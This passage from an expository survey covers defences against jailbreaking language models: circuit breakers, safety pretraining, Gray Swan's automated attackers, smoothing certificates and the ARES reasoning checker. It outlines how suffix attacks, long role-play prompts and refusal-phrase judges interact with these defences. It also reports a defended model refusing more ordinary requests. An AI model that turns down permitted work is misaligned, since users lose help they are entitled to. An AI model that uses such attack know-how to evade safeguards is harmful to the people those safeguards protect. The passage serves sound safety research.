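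The reasoning has something in common with certification. Zou and colleagues wanted to cover "a well defined set" of harmful outputs rather than every prompt, and that set ought to be smaller. But training on examples from the set does not prove that the model cannot produce the other outputs in it. In their tests, protection against one category of harm depended largely on how close that category was to those used in training.

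On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten conditions, nine of them attacks. For the suffix attack alone, it fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. General ability scores hardly changed, but the model refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to content a model should never produce. The method would not protect an image classifier, because no label is harmful in itself.

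Such defences have generally looked weaker under later, stronger attacks than in the papers that introduced them. Schwinn (2024) found this for circuit breakers in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found it for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Safety pretraining comes closer to the wholesale change that the suffix attack paper had called for. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) changed the text that a model first learns from. The team was mostly at Carnegie Mellon and included Kolter, Zou and Robey. They scored web pages for harmfulness, rewrote the milder harmful ones as educational material, and turned the worst into moral lessons and into conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages so that the finished model could avoid continuations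 likely to produce the tag.

They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and then trained it further on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens a model's refusals. After this, their model complied with 8.4% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a conventionally trained model. A model trained with all the harmful text removed did worse than both, complying with 43.8%, possibly because it had never learned how to respond to such material.

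Maini and colleagues measured these rates with requests from standard lists, which are a much easier test than a suffix search run against the finished model. They favor starting early because, they argue, later training hides harmful knowledge without removing it. The evidence for that is decent, but we can infer little from it about a determined attacker.

In an invited talk the same year, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, Kolter (2025) said developers need to be able to "strictly enforce" their policies on AI systems. The abstract lists only methods for resisting jailbreaks, safety pretraining, and ways to stop others from copying a model by training on its outputs. It does not mention certificates or proofs, although "strictly enforce" sounds like a demand for guarantees.

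### Gray Swan

Nine of the circuit breakers paper's ten authors listed Gray Swan as an affiliation, so Kolter and Fredrikson had founded the company by June 2024. Fredrikson runs it, and Kolter is its chief technical adviser. The paper also introduced Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with related methods and scored even better in the tests. Its authors therefore had a commercial interest in the results.

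The company mostly offers organised attacks on AI models. It runs public contests with prizes for breaking them, and about 15,000 people have joined its online community. It has also trained its own attacking models, called Shade, which Anthropic has used to test how well its own models resist hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. A separate product, Cygnal, is a filter that enforces a customer's policies.

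In the Latent Space interview of June 2026, Kolter said Shade had become better than people at breaking models. Fredrikson qualified this, saying Shade finds more failures in a fixed time on a particular set of tasks. Kolter also said the company was "still fundamentally addressing an unsolved problem". A business that protects systems already in use has little choice but to work without guarantees, since no certificate covers the models its customers run. The business also gave the two founders a lasting reason to improve attacks.

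### What the guarantees of 2025 and 2026 cover

Fredrikson continued to certify image classifiers, but most of the recent guarantees for language models come from people outside the original Carnegie Mellon groups. Many of these guarantees build on smoothing. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses proofs and attacks together. If an attack succeeds on 30% of requests, the model's true robustness cannot be above 70%. A smoothing certificate gives a lower bound that holds against every permitted attack. The true robustness lies between these two bounds, and the gap between them is the remaining uncertainty.

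That work tests suffixes of 20 tokens on four models, including GPT-4o, and recognises refusals by their wording. Such a rule can overcount or undercount jailbreaks. When SmoothLLM changed 20% of the characters in a prompt, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense. The judge counted that reply as a jailbreak because it contained no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry".

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* deletes random parts of the prompt instead of adding noise. If an attack is only a few tokens long, many of the shortened copies will not contain it, and the vote can rely on those. Certificates of this type cover attacks up to a certain number of tokens, which a long role-play prompt or a complete rewording can easily exceed. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a general theory for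 evaluating any defence of this family and reports that its own version works on models whose parameters are secret.

Eric Wong has continued to prove guarantees about models more steadily than his few papers on image certificates suggest. His University of Pennsylvania publication list includes papers from 2023 and 2025 with guarantees for feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer. The 2023 method adapts smoothing by randomly dropping parts of the input. It certifies that an explanation is stable, but not that an attacker can't change the answer.

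His group's guarantee for reasoning involves no attacker. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is about detecting mistakes that a language model makes on its own in step-by-step working. If a model miscopies a number in step 3, step 5 may follow from step 4 and still be wrong. An ordinary checker that reads the whole solution at once can miss this because it accepts the earlier mistake as a premise.

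Their method, ARES, judges each step using only claims that have already passed. It uses an entailment model, which estimates the probability that a set of premises supports a claim. If the model gives a step a probability of 0.7, ARES keeps that step as a premise in about 70% of its simulated runs and drops it from the rest. A step's score is its average probability over all the runs.

The theorem says how many runs are enough. For a solution with m steps, the estimated scores are all within ε of their exact values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of runs is at least

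N = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

With ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 runs. The exact value is the score the entailment model would give after averaging over every possible combination of premises, not the probability that the step is true. ARES can therefore estimate this value accurately and still give a step the wrong score if the entailment model is unreliable on mathematics.

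ARES averaged 72.1% over four benchmarks on a score that combines catching errors with avoiding false alarms, 8.2 points better than earlier methods. But on one benchmark, PRMBench, a plain language-model judge did about as well. The score also depended heavily on the entailment model. On another benchmark, DeltaBench, ARES scored 0.71 out of 1 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.50 with the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, although the theorem holds equally for both.
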